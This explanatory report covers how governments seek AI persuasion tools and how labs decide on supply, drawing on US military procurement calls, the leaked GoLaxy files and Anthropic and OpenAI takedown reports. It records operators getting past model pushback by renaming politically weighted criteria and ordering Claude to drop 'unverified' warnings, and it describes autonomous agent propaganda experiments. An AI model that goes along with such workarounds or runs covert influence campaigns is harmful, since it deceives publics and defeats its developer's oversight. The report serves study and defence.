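# State demand for AI persuasion tools, and how labs and governments decide who gets them

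## What a lab is deciding when a government wants persuasion tools

Generative AI models can write text, translate it, read it aloud in a chosen voice and animate a face to match. Governments use these abilities to address publics at home and abroad, sometimes openly and sometimes under invented names. Democracies are interested too, and US Special Operations Command has looked to industry for such tools. AI labs, the companies that build the models, therefore have to decide whether to supply a government that wants help with persuasion, in what form and on what terms. This is a decision about access, and when the customer is abroad it is also a decision about exports, whether or not the law counts the supply as one.

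### The basic terms

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who opens a hundred social media accounts that look like those of ordinary citizens and has them all push one political view for a week. A threat report is a company's published account of misuse it found on its service and stopped.

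Definitions of influence operations differ on whether they must be covert. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, says they "typically" conceal their origin, while *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* counts only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. A state broadcaster that airs distorted news under its own name could therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not the paper's.

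A message is overt when it states its source and covert when it hides or falsifies that source. A health ministry communicates overtly when it posts a vaccination notice on its own page, and covertly when it publishes the same notice as the words of an invented mother, even if every sentence in the notice is true. Republishing can also make overt material covert. Anthropic found operators who took articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets, removed the attribution and presented them as independent local reporting.

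Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI, such as a recording that uses a president's cloned voice to concede an election. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

A persuasion tool is an AI model or product used to produce, target or test messages meant to change opinions or behaviour. Software that drafts fifty versions of an anti-smoking advert and measures which one works is a persuasion tool, and so is a dashboard for running fake accounts. Knowing that a tool persuades is therefore little help to a lab deciding whether to provide it. Researchers often separate manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which offers honest arguments that the person can come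 to endorse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

### Why general-purpose models raise the question

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that people can adapt the same general-purpose language models to grammar correction and translation or to phishing and spam. Legitimate and deceptive uses overlap even more in persuasion. A ministry might ask a model to put a measles notice into Hausa, in the warm, informal tone that young mothers trust. The model does almost the same work when it writes a post to be published under the name of an invented Hausa-speaking mother. The difference is the name on the post, which the customer adds after the text has left the lab's computers.

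Much of the work in an influence operation does not look like propaganda. Anthropic found operators who had used Claude to draft employment contracts, staff scoring schemes and target databases as well as articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who combine AI with websites and social media accounts and may use different models at different stages. A lab whose model is used only for translation could see only ordinary translation work.

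*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) forecast that language models could change which actors run influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. For instance, personalised messages might become cheap to produce, and text written fresh each time would be harder to spot than copied and pasted text. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the use of AI to influence people in the real world was documented but not yet widespread.

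### Who takes part

Governments buy through contractors, so the people who approach a lab may not work for the ministry, military or intelligence service that wants the tool. Some contractors are influence-for-hire firms, private companies that run influence operations for paying clients and give those clients deniability. Anthropic traced one operation to a French digital advertising agency and another to an Istanbul technology company. In two of its cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary commercial business, so an unremarkable client list is weak evidence about any one job.

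Other companies also sell synthetic voices and video avatars (on-screen presenters generated by software), and they face the same choice as the labs about a narrower product. Social platforms distribute the finished messages and carry out takedowns, removing accounts, pages or sites that belong to an operation. Export authorities decide whether a supplier needs a licence to serve a customer abroad.

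Labs and platforms see different stages of an influence operation. A platform usually first sees an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic says it sees operations while the operators are still planning the campaign and choosing targets, but loses sight of them once the campaign goes live.

### The forms a supply can take

Solaiman places the ways of releasing a model on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each step towards openness makes outside research easier and control harder. A government customer can expect one of five forms of access.

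| Form of supply | What the customer gets | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat account | A web page or app | Read conversations, refuse requests, close the account |
| Programming interface (API) | A channel through which the customer's own software sends requests to the model | The same, and limit volume; the product built around the model stays out of view |
| Tuned model | A version trained further on the customer's examples, run by the supplier | Monitor and withdraw it, though the extra training can weaken its safeguards |
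| Installation on the government's machines | A private copy | Rely mainly on the contract |
| Downloadable weights | A copy for anybody | Improve later versions |

The chat account, the programming interface and the tuned model in this table are all hosted access, meaning the model stays on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can monitor its use and stop it. A press officer who types a request into ChatGPT is using hosted access. (Solaiman uses the term only for the simple app or web page.) Researchers call the underlying idea structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it as a developer offering a capability through a controlled interface in order to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The paper proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access, which is mostly up to developers at present.

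Labs already supply AI to governments. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only supply to the US military in which OpenAI runs the safety software, including classifiers that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The agreement excludes edge devices, which run a model on the spot instead of on the supplier's servers. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the customer stays within the agreed limits. A lab can also adapt the product itself. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that Anthropic developed ClaudeGov specifically for the US intelligence community.

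A ministry may have good reasons to want to run the model on its own premises, chiefly to keep its data secret, but the supplier can then see little of how the model is used. Solaiman considered limiting downloads to approved users an unreliable technical control, because the developer cannot fully monitor whether those users pass the files on. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its developer began offering hosted access.

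Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run, and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 this way. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the developer cannot detect abuse or trace it to a source, users can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can force a locally run model to label its output as AI-made. Release is also irreversible, whereas a lab that keeps a model closed can still open it later. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself releases models openly, co-wrote the framework.

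Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This limits misuse by lone individuals more than misuse by governments, which are among the best-resourced actors. A lab that publishes the weights of a leading model has in effect given every government access before any of them asked.

### How investigators grade an operation's spread

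Threat reports often grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo set out in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. The scale measures how many platforms carry the content and how many communities see it. Platforms include social media, newspapers and celebrities' public statements. A community, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper, is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source.

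Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories. The examples below come from his later chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2022).

1. The content stays in one community on one platform. A cluster of automated Twitter accounts that repost only each other belongs here.
2. The content reaches several platforms but one community, or several communities on one platform. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion put forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them.
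3. Several communities on several platforms share it. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage got this far in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its videos and posts.
4. Mainstream media repeat it uncritically. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets in a story about Starbucks that came from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts.
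5. A celebrity or politician amplifies it. Secondary Infektion jumped here from Category Two when the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiled trade documents that it had planted online.
6. It sets off a policy response or other concrete action. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation known as Indian Chronicles had staged.

In 2020, the top category also included any operation that called for violence. In 2022, Nimmo required a credible risk of real-world effect, with specific signs of intent and ability, so a generic threat no longer qualifies. Nimmo also advised grading a long campaign moment by moment. For example, Spamouflage was mostly in Category Two, but it reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

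Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* points out that investigators can apply the scale immediately, using public posts and articles, without measuring how the audience behaved. However, the scale records how far an operation spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo was explicit that it gauges potential impact, since an operation fails if nobody sees it but may still achieve nothing if many people do. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and hardly any threat report can meet it.

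Nimmo's scale can mislead in two more ways when the client is a state. First, it can score an operation too low. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* describes operations that can succeed without wide exposure, such as fake personas that slowly befriend members of a small group. Second, it can score an operation too high when the operator already controls a broadcaster. Anthropic put a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic at Category Four because a radio station aired its content every day, but according to the account Anthropic cites, the Russian mercenary group Wagner had created that station. Category Four was a test of whether outsiders could get their content into other people's media, and a government with its own station passes as soon as that station airs the content. Still, Anthropic did find the widest genuine reach where state media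 handled distribution.

### The order of the decision

A lab that receives such a request has eight questions to answer, and answering them in order saves work. The first three concern the capability, and the lab can start on them before it knows much about the customer. Legal checks come later because they depend on both the use and the user. Negotiating over monitoring comes after the legal checks because it is pointless if the law forbids supplying the tool. A later answer can still reopen an earlier one, for example if a contractor turns out to be acting for a ministry it had not mentioned.

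1. What does the customer want? "Multilingual content" may mean a translated health notice or a network of invented citizens.
2. What does the model add? The added effect is what the operation achieves with this model beyond what it would achieve without it.
3. Does refusal matter? The operator may turn to substitution, switching to another model or to human labour. A refusal then keeps the lab out of the operation without stopping it.
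4. Who is asking, and who stands behind them?
5. What does the law forbid or require? Besides sanctions and licences this takes in end-use controls, rules that restrict a supply because of what the buyer will do with it, whatever the item is.
6. Which uses will the lab allow? Plenty of covert persuasion may be lawful where the customer sits, and the lab's answer has to cover its own government too.
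7. On what terms, and in which form of supply? A promise not to run fake accounts is worth more when the lab can see the requests.
8. What will the lab do if the customer breaks the terms? With hosted access it can cut the customer off the same day. Once the weights are on a ministry's own machines, it has a contract and perhaps a lawsuit.

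## What governments ask for: procurement papers and contractors' documents

To learn what government customers want, a lab can start with the documents that buyers and sellers of persuasion tools wrote for each other. The most detailed come from the United States, where military offices publish calls for proposals, and from China, where someone leaked the files of a contractor called GoLaxy. These documents don't prove that any government used the tools, because an American call may never lead to a purchase and a contractor has good reason to oversell its product.

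### US Special Operations Command

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) directs the American military's special forces, whose missions include influencing foreign audiences. The Pentagon calls this work psychological operations. It used a milder name, military information support operations, from 2010 until the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the old one. The official definition is conveying selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately their behaviour, which covers both signed leaflets and fake accounts.

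In August 2025, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* published parts of a list of technologies that U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) hopes to buy. SOCOM wants a system of several language models, each with its own role, to scale up influence operations with little human instruction. The software would collect posts from the internet, analyse them and reply with messages that fit the operation's aims. SOCOM also wants it to "suppress dissenting arguments" and to produce source material that friendly messages can cite.

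In one passage, SOCOM wants the program to access the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people or groups who try to counter or discredit American messages. The program would then use what it finds to write a message aimed at that person or group. Accessing a profile may only mean reading a public page, but accessing somebody's systems sounds like hacking, so a supplier would have to ask SOCOM which it means.

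SOCOM also wants to rehearse campaigns before launching them. Software agents would take the roles of a planning team and try out ideas on other agents that stand in for real individuals and groups. More ambitiously, SOCOM wants "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which planners could run different scenarios. The list also includes deepfakes for offensive use, which SOCOM had already requested in an earlier version published with The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023).

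The list is probably the July 2025 amendment of SOCOM's *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces* (2025), a standing call, opened in 2020, for short proposals from companies and universities. We can learn little about propaganda software from the time frame of five to seven years, because it applies to everything in the call, including cameras and sensors, and was the same in the 2023 version.

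No public record shows that SOCOM has bought the system. Its next general invitation to vendors, opened in February (SOCOM, 2026), lists twelve areas of interest, none of which mentions influence or psychological operations. SOCOM can add areas in later calls, so the omission is weak evidence that it has lost interest. It may also get part of what it wants from general-purpose models. DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* noted that the Pentagon's AI office had awarded $200 million contracts to several vendors of frontier AI two weeks before the amendment.

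SOCOM spokesperson Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI require human oversight and decision-making, and that SOCOM's online influence work follows US law and does not target the American public. Human oversight is hard to reconcile with SOCOM's stated reason for wanting automation, which is that online debate moves too fast for its personnel to keep up. Lessard's statement leaves open whether a person would approve every reply, which would lose much of the speed SOCOM wants, or only a campaign's aims, which would let the software choose what to say and whom to answer. US law and Pentagon policy generally bar the military from targeting American audiences, but Americans can still read posts on open platforms.

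### Other American requests

The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate (IWTSD), a Pentagon office that pays companies to develop prototypes, asked for some of the same things five months earlier. IWTSD's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) 25S5000* (2025) requests tools that profile a target audience and simulate its responses to messages from friendly forces. The office also wanted automated ways to measure how well a narrative performs, and software that checks a planned product against Pentagon policy and summarises the legal analysis for commanders. The same announcement covers a backpack-sized leaflet printer and a loudspeaker that aims sound at a single person over 100 metres away.

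IWTSD also asked for text-to-video software that needs little computing power. This suggests the military wants to run the model on its own equipment, since a buyer using a supplier's servers would have little reason to care how much computing power the software needs.

Some government customers buy without issuing a formal call. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), based on interviews and a workshop with military influence staff, found that the Pentagon acquires generative AI tools piecemeal. Some units buy off-the-shelf products with their operating budgets because the approval chain is shorter, so a psychological operations unit might be an ordinary subscriber to a lab's product. RAND advised the Pentagon to buy widely useful tools such as ChatGPT centrally and to leave specialised ones to the units that need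 them. Its example of a specialised tool is the Army's Ghost Machine, which operators use to mimic, target and influence enemy soldiers.

### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution. In April 2025 a security researcher sent 399 pages of its internal documents to Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, who studied them with his colleague Brett Benson. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the leaker appeared to be an employee angry about pay and working conditions. The pages are now public in Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

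GoLaxy's main product is an "intelligent propaganda system" called GoPro. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab analysed the files. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* describes the system's four parts as GoLaxy pitched them.

1. **Monitoring.** GoPro gathers political news and posts, tracks which topics are gaining attention and records the stance of major accounts. The New York Times found that GoLaxy's intake included 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook.
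2. **Choosing targets.** The system narrows a large group down to the people who matter. GoLaxy claims that it filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to find about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders.
3. **Writing.** AI tools draft text, rewrite it in several styles and tailor it to a particular audience.
4. **Posting.** Staff coordinate hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms from one dashboard, which publishes, comments and reposts automatically.

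Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), that GoLaxy mines social media to build personal profiles that estimate each person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. An invented persona can then like and comment on that person's posts and write to them in a matching tone.

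GoLaxy claims two main campaigns. It says it pushed messages playing down public opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. It also says that before Taiwan's January 2024 election it followed the presidential campaigns online, counting 634,448 items in one week, and recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. A related project would have sorted people in the news into hardline, friendly, swing and objective groups, with at least 1,000 names in each. GoLaxy also planned at least 100 virtual personas able to converse in Mandarin, Hoklo (the language many Taiwanese speak at home) and English.

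The files also contain data on Americans. According to The New York Times, GoLaxy claims to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other political and public figures, as well as 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. The figure of 117 is uncertain, because Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) described the 117 as sitting lawmakers, while The Online Citizen described a dashboard with data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The repeated 117 may be a coincidence or a misreading.

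GoLaxy denies most of this. It told The New York Times that it is an independent commercial company, has built no bot network and did no work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it had not specially collected data on US officials. Two things count against the denial. After reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its government work from its website, and The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* quotes Goldstein on watching a whole section about government relationships disappear. GoLaxy's Taiwan database also holds about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every resident.

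The files are stronger evidence of GoLaxy's ties to the state than of its claimed success. GoLaxy lists as clients China's internet regulator, the government's Taiwan Affairs Office and an army unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government directs the company from day to day.

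There is little evidence that the system worked as GoLaxy advertised. Goldstein and Benson acknowledged that the papers include no examples of conversations between personas and real users. The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and post propaganda automatically, or how effective its campaigns were. Former US officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy operation in the United States. Doublethink Lab could confidently tie only four social media accounts to the company, compared with the hundreds in its pitch.

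Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong work concerned a law passed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so GoLaxy cannot have run it on the kind of model that a lab would supply today. The New York Times found that GoLaxy's public platform has since begun to use a DeepSeek model.

### The market around GoLaxy

GoLaxy belongs to an established industry. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund study, Ohlberg (2026) traced China's market for "public sentiment" services through company websites and procurement records. The Communist Party treats online anger as a threat to its rule, and officials who let it spread can damage their careers. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbreaks of online anger. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus now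 routinely pay companies to watch what people write about them. Many vendors compete for this work, and a large share are offshoots of state media.

Some of these companies also sell tools for steering the discussion. Their apps let an administrator hand out talking points, assign commenting tasks to staff or volunteers and check who has completed them. One app, Xinjiang Positive Energy, lets users share approved content about the region with one click. Ohlberg found that most of these products still depend on human operators, although vendors market them as "smart", and that fully autonomous systems appear to be largely in testing.

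Demand for work on foreign platforms usually grows out of domestic monitoring. Even small cities with little international exposure want their contractors to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts there, because a scandal can start abroad. The other source of demand is military and intelligence units, which seldom publish what they buy. TRS, a competitor of GoLaxy, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers.

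China has plenty of people who can comment in Chinese, but few with the language skills to do it convincingly abroad. Ohlberg expects language models to ease that shortage. GoLaxy's staff complained of other obstacles, namely limited funding and trouble creating fake personas on Facebook, and they called Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments". The company was also small, with a valuation of $44.2 million in August 2022, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

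Chinese companies do export some tools of political control. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines a leak from Geedge Networks, another offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The company sold systems that monitor and censor internet traffic to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. These systems do not write messages, so the leak is not evidence that Chinese companies export persuasion tools.

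### Governments that use synthetic media openly

Governments also use synthetic media under their own names. China's state news agency, Xinhua, presented an AI-generated newsreader in 2018. In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson who reads out consular statements that the ministry's staff write. In February 2025 President Trump used his own account to post an AI-generated video showing Gaza as a luxury resort.

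As with the measles notice, a supplier may not be able to tell from the order which kind of customer sent it. Ukraine's ministry and a covert operator who wants a fake news presenter both need a believable face, a clear voice and a fluent script.

### The requests sorted by task

RAND observed that generative AI mostly multiplies what influence staff can already do. Sorting the requests by task shows how much of the work a general-purpose model can take over and what the buyer must still supply.

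| Task | Who wants it | What an ordinary model already does | What the buyer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | SOCOM, IWTSD, GoLaxy's clients, Chinese public bodies | Summarises and classifies posts | A feed of posts |
| Drafting | SOCOM, IWTSD, GoLaxy | Writes and rewrites in almost any style; related models make video and speech | Aims and facts |
| Translation | GoLaxy, Chinese vendors working abroad | Translates and adapts tone, best in widely used languages | A native speaker to check it |
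| Targeting | SOCOM, GoLaxy | Infers a person's views from their posts and writes to suit them | Personal data |
| Testing | SOCOM, IWTSD | Plays a described person and reacts to a message | Evidence that real people react the same way |
| Posting | SOCOM, GoLaxy | Chooses and sends posts when connected to accounts | Accounts that platforms do not detect |

Drafting and translation need no special product, and anyone with a chat account can get them. Monitoring and targeting depend on the data the customer supplies. Testing is the least settled of the six, because a model will always produce a reaction, but the planner cannot tell from that alone whether a real audience would share it. SOCOM's simulated societies would raise the same problem for every person they simulate.

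Recent experiments show that models can also handle posting, at least in simulation. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), researchers at the University of Southern California built an artificial social network in which some AI agents acted as ordinary users and others as operators promoting a political candidate and a shared hashtag. The operators coordinated their campaign without human direction, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026). The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik went further with IO Factory, a project that ran campaigns on open-weight models. People set the aim and limits of each campaign, then a manager agent and its operators chose every action, according to TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*. One campaign aimed to increase support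 for eating insects.

Neither experiment involved getting past a real platform's defences, which GoLaxy struggled to do. Its staff wrote detailed procedures to make each fake account look like one person with one device, but still described creating convincing accounts as a bottleneck. The same model is therefore more useful to a customer that already controls such accounts, or can look up 23 million household records, than to one that has only the model.

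## What takedown reports show states doing

SOCOM's wish list and GoLaxy's pitches record what a government wanted or what a contractor hoped to sell it. Takedown reports cover a later stage, when someone is already using a model on a real audience. Most of these users opened ordinary accounts without asking a lab for anything. They often used VPNs, which disguise where an internet connection comes from, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and Anthropic blocks it from Iran.

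### What each kind of investigator can see

A lab sees what its customers type and what its model answers, so it can learn things that readers of the finished posts can't. Anthropic's Iranian users took care to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude their institutions and job titles. A lab can also compare its records with published material. Anthropic found a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly.

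A lab sees less of an operation when the operators use several tools. One operator in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably made them with another company's model. Operators' own figures do little to fill this gap. Users who ran fake accounts in Malaysia built a dashboard with Claude that credited one senior official's account with millions of views, but Anthropic could not check the number because it came from the operators' own software.

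A platform has data on posts, the reactions to them and how each account connects. For example, Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer, published articles about the war between the United States and Iran. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), X's data showed the account connecting through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's data placed it in Iran. But a platform can seldom tell whether an AI model wrote a post, or which one.

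Outside researchers work mostly from public material, so they can study operations that no company has reported. They compare posting times, repeated hashtags and visual errors in videos, and occasionally get leaked papers. The research group INPACT, which runs the project All Eyes on Wagner, found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions belonging to a Russian influence network in Africa. But outside researchers usually have to infer who controls an account from its behaviour.

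These investigators publish only what they caught and chose to write about. Anthropic selected its nine influence cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), but nobody knows how many it missed. An early takedown also keeps an operation's score low, because it stops the operators before they can build an audience.

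Geography also skews the record. An account in Moscow breaks OpenAI's rules simply by connecting to ChatGPT, while a ministry in a country that OpenAI serves attracts attention only through its requests. So the lack of a case about an American or British agency in these reports is weak evidence that no such case exists.

### A Russian radio station and four newsdesks

Anthropic's most detailed account of a working operation describes one in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user supplied Radio Lengo Songo with daily material that praised Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. The user coordinated this work with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. The user had Claude turn talking points into scripts and posts and remove the habits of style that give away AI text.

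The operators also used the same account to manage staff. Claude drafted contracts requiring staff to be loyal to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", and wrote political criteria for scoring their articles. The operators did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. The user also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, and kept files on opposition politicians.

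The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in return for airtime. Listeners would have taken the material for ordinary national programming.

Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. It adds that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, is thought to have taken control of Politology in late 2023. Other evidence supports this attribution. The invoices found by INPACT, which gave Anthropic the original tip, were tied to a man coordinating Politology's activities in the same country. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) also cites leaked internal documents that describe the SVR's takeover, which the journalism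 network Forbidden Stories published in February 2026.

Anthropic also removed four accounts whose users worked as a newsdesk for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles that ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets repeated the stories, which made it look as if several newsrooms had confirmed a single claim. The former editor also spread invented, defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

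A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live television, and Anthropic confirmed at least one case of this text being broadcast. In one of the operations linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and state everything as fact.

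Anthropic has high confidence that the four users passed their work to state media. It could not determine how much of the outlets' total output had gone through Claude, and it did not assign the case a Breakout category. The published items it could match ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to the broadcast script. RT and Sputnik published much of this material under their own names. The covert part was the chain of apparently independent outlets and channels that repeated it.

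### "Dark Clark" in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that hid behind invented organisations or people. OpenAI called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after "Mia Clark", the fake head of the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America and the Indian diaspora there, but it mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Some of the operators' activity also targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

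The operators hired salaried researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Lautman, the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the center because they had used ChatGPT to write reports on pay scales and hiring and firing decisions (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

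The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes exceptions in which they used it to create forged "leaked" documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one fake clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny this.

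In the operation's widest success, the operators claimed to have emailed schools while posing as education officials in Lima and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. They reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories about the events, some of which quoted a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

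OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The articles and the politician's reaction are public, but the account of how they came about relies partly on claims by the operators, who had reasons to boast. OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned against accepting their claims at face value.

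There is good evidence that Russians ran the operation. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and appeared to be based in Russia, but OpenAI could not say which organisation employed them. They asked about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They could have been Politology staff reporting on their own work, or a different group passing off Politology's work as its own.

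OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed another Russian-promoted "think tank" in August, the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 34 of 36 sampled articles on its experts' pages were copies of other people's work. OpenAI placed that operation at the lower end of Category Three. Neither front depended on a model to fill its pages. ChatGPT had not written the Burke website's content, and the Social Research Center, the more convincing of the two, paid local staff to write most of its own.

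### Iranian institutions and invented journalists

The three Iranian accounts that Anthropic removed belonged to people working within, or on behalf of, named propaganda bodies:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is part of the culture ministry and works abroad through cultural attachés
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, whose staff ran a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad
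- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

They used Claude largely for planning. It helped them create operating manuals, systems of invented personas, databases of targets and schedules for amplifying posts. The ICCO user produced ministry documents with official branding, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that the messages should appear to come from others.

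Claude also helped the users produce content. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" named Manjanegh, or Catapult, in which dozens of activists repackaged public reports from Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services. The Bina user wrote in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's ruling system. During the 2026 war, the network attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings. The users worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

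Anthropic's attribution is unusually strong because the users named their institutions, their documents carried official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of the people involved. The evidence of reach is much weaker. Anthropic rated the case Category Three after finding the content on several platforms, including IRGC-aligned channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service. Those channels already shared the IRGC's views, so their posts do not show that the content reached anyone new, let alone persuaded them.

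The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report, "Bogus Bylines", targeted foreign editors. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries including the United States. They used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or syndicated under these names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest was from July 2025, and the articles became more frequent after the war began in 2026.

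OpenAI rated the articles Category Four. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but follower counts are weak evidence of who read an article, and many of the articles drew few comments.

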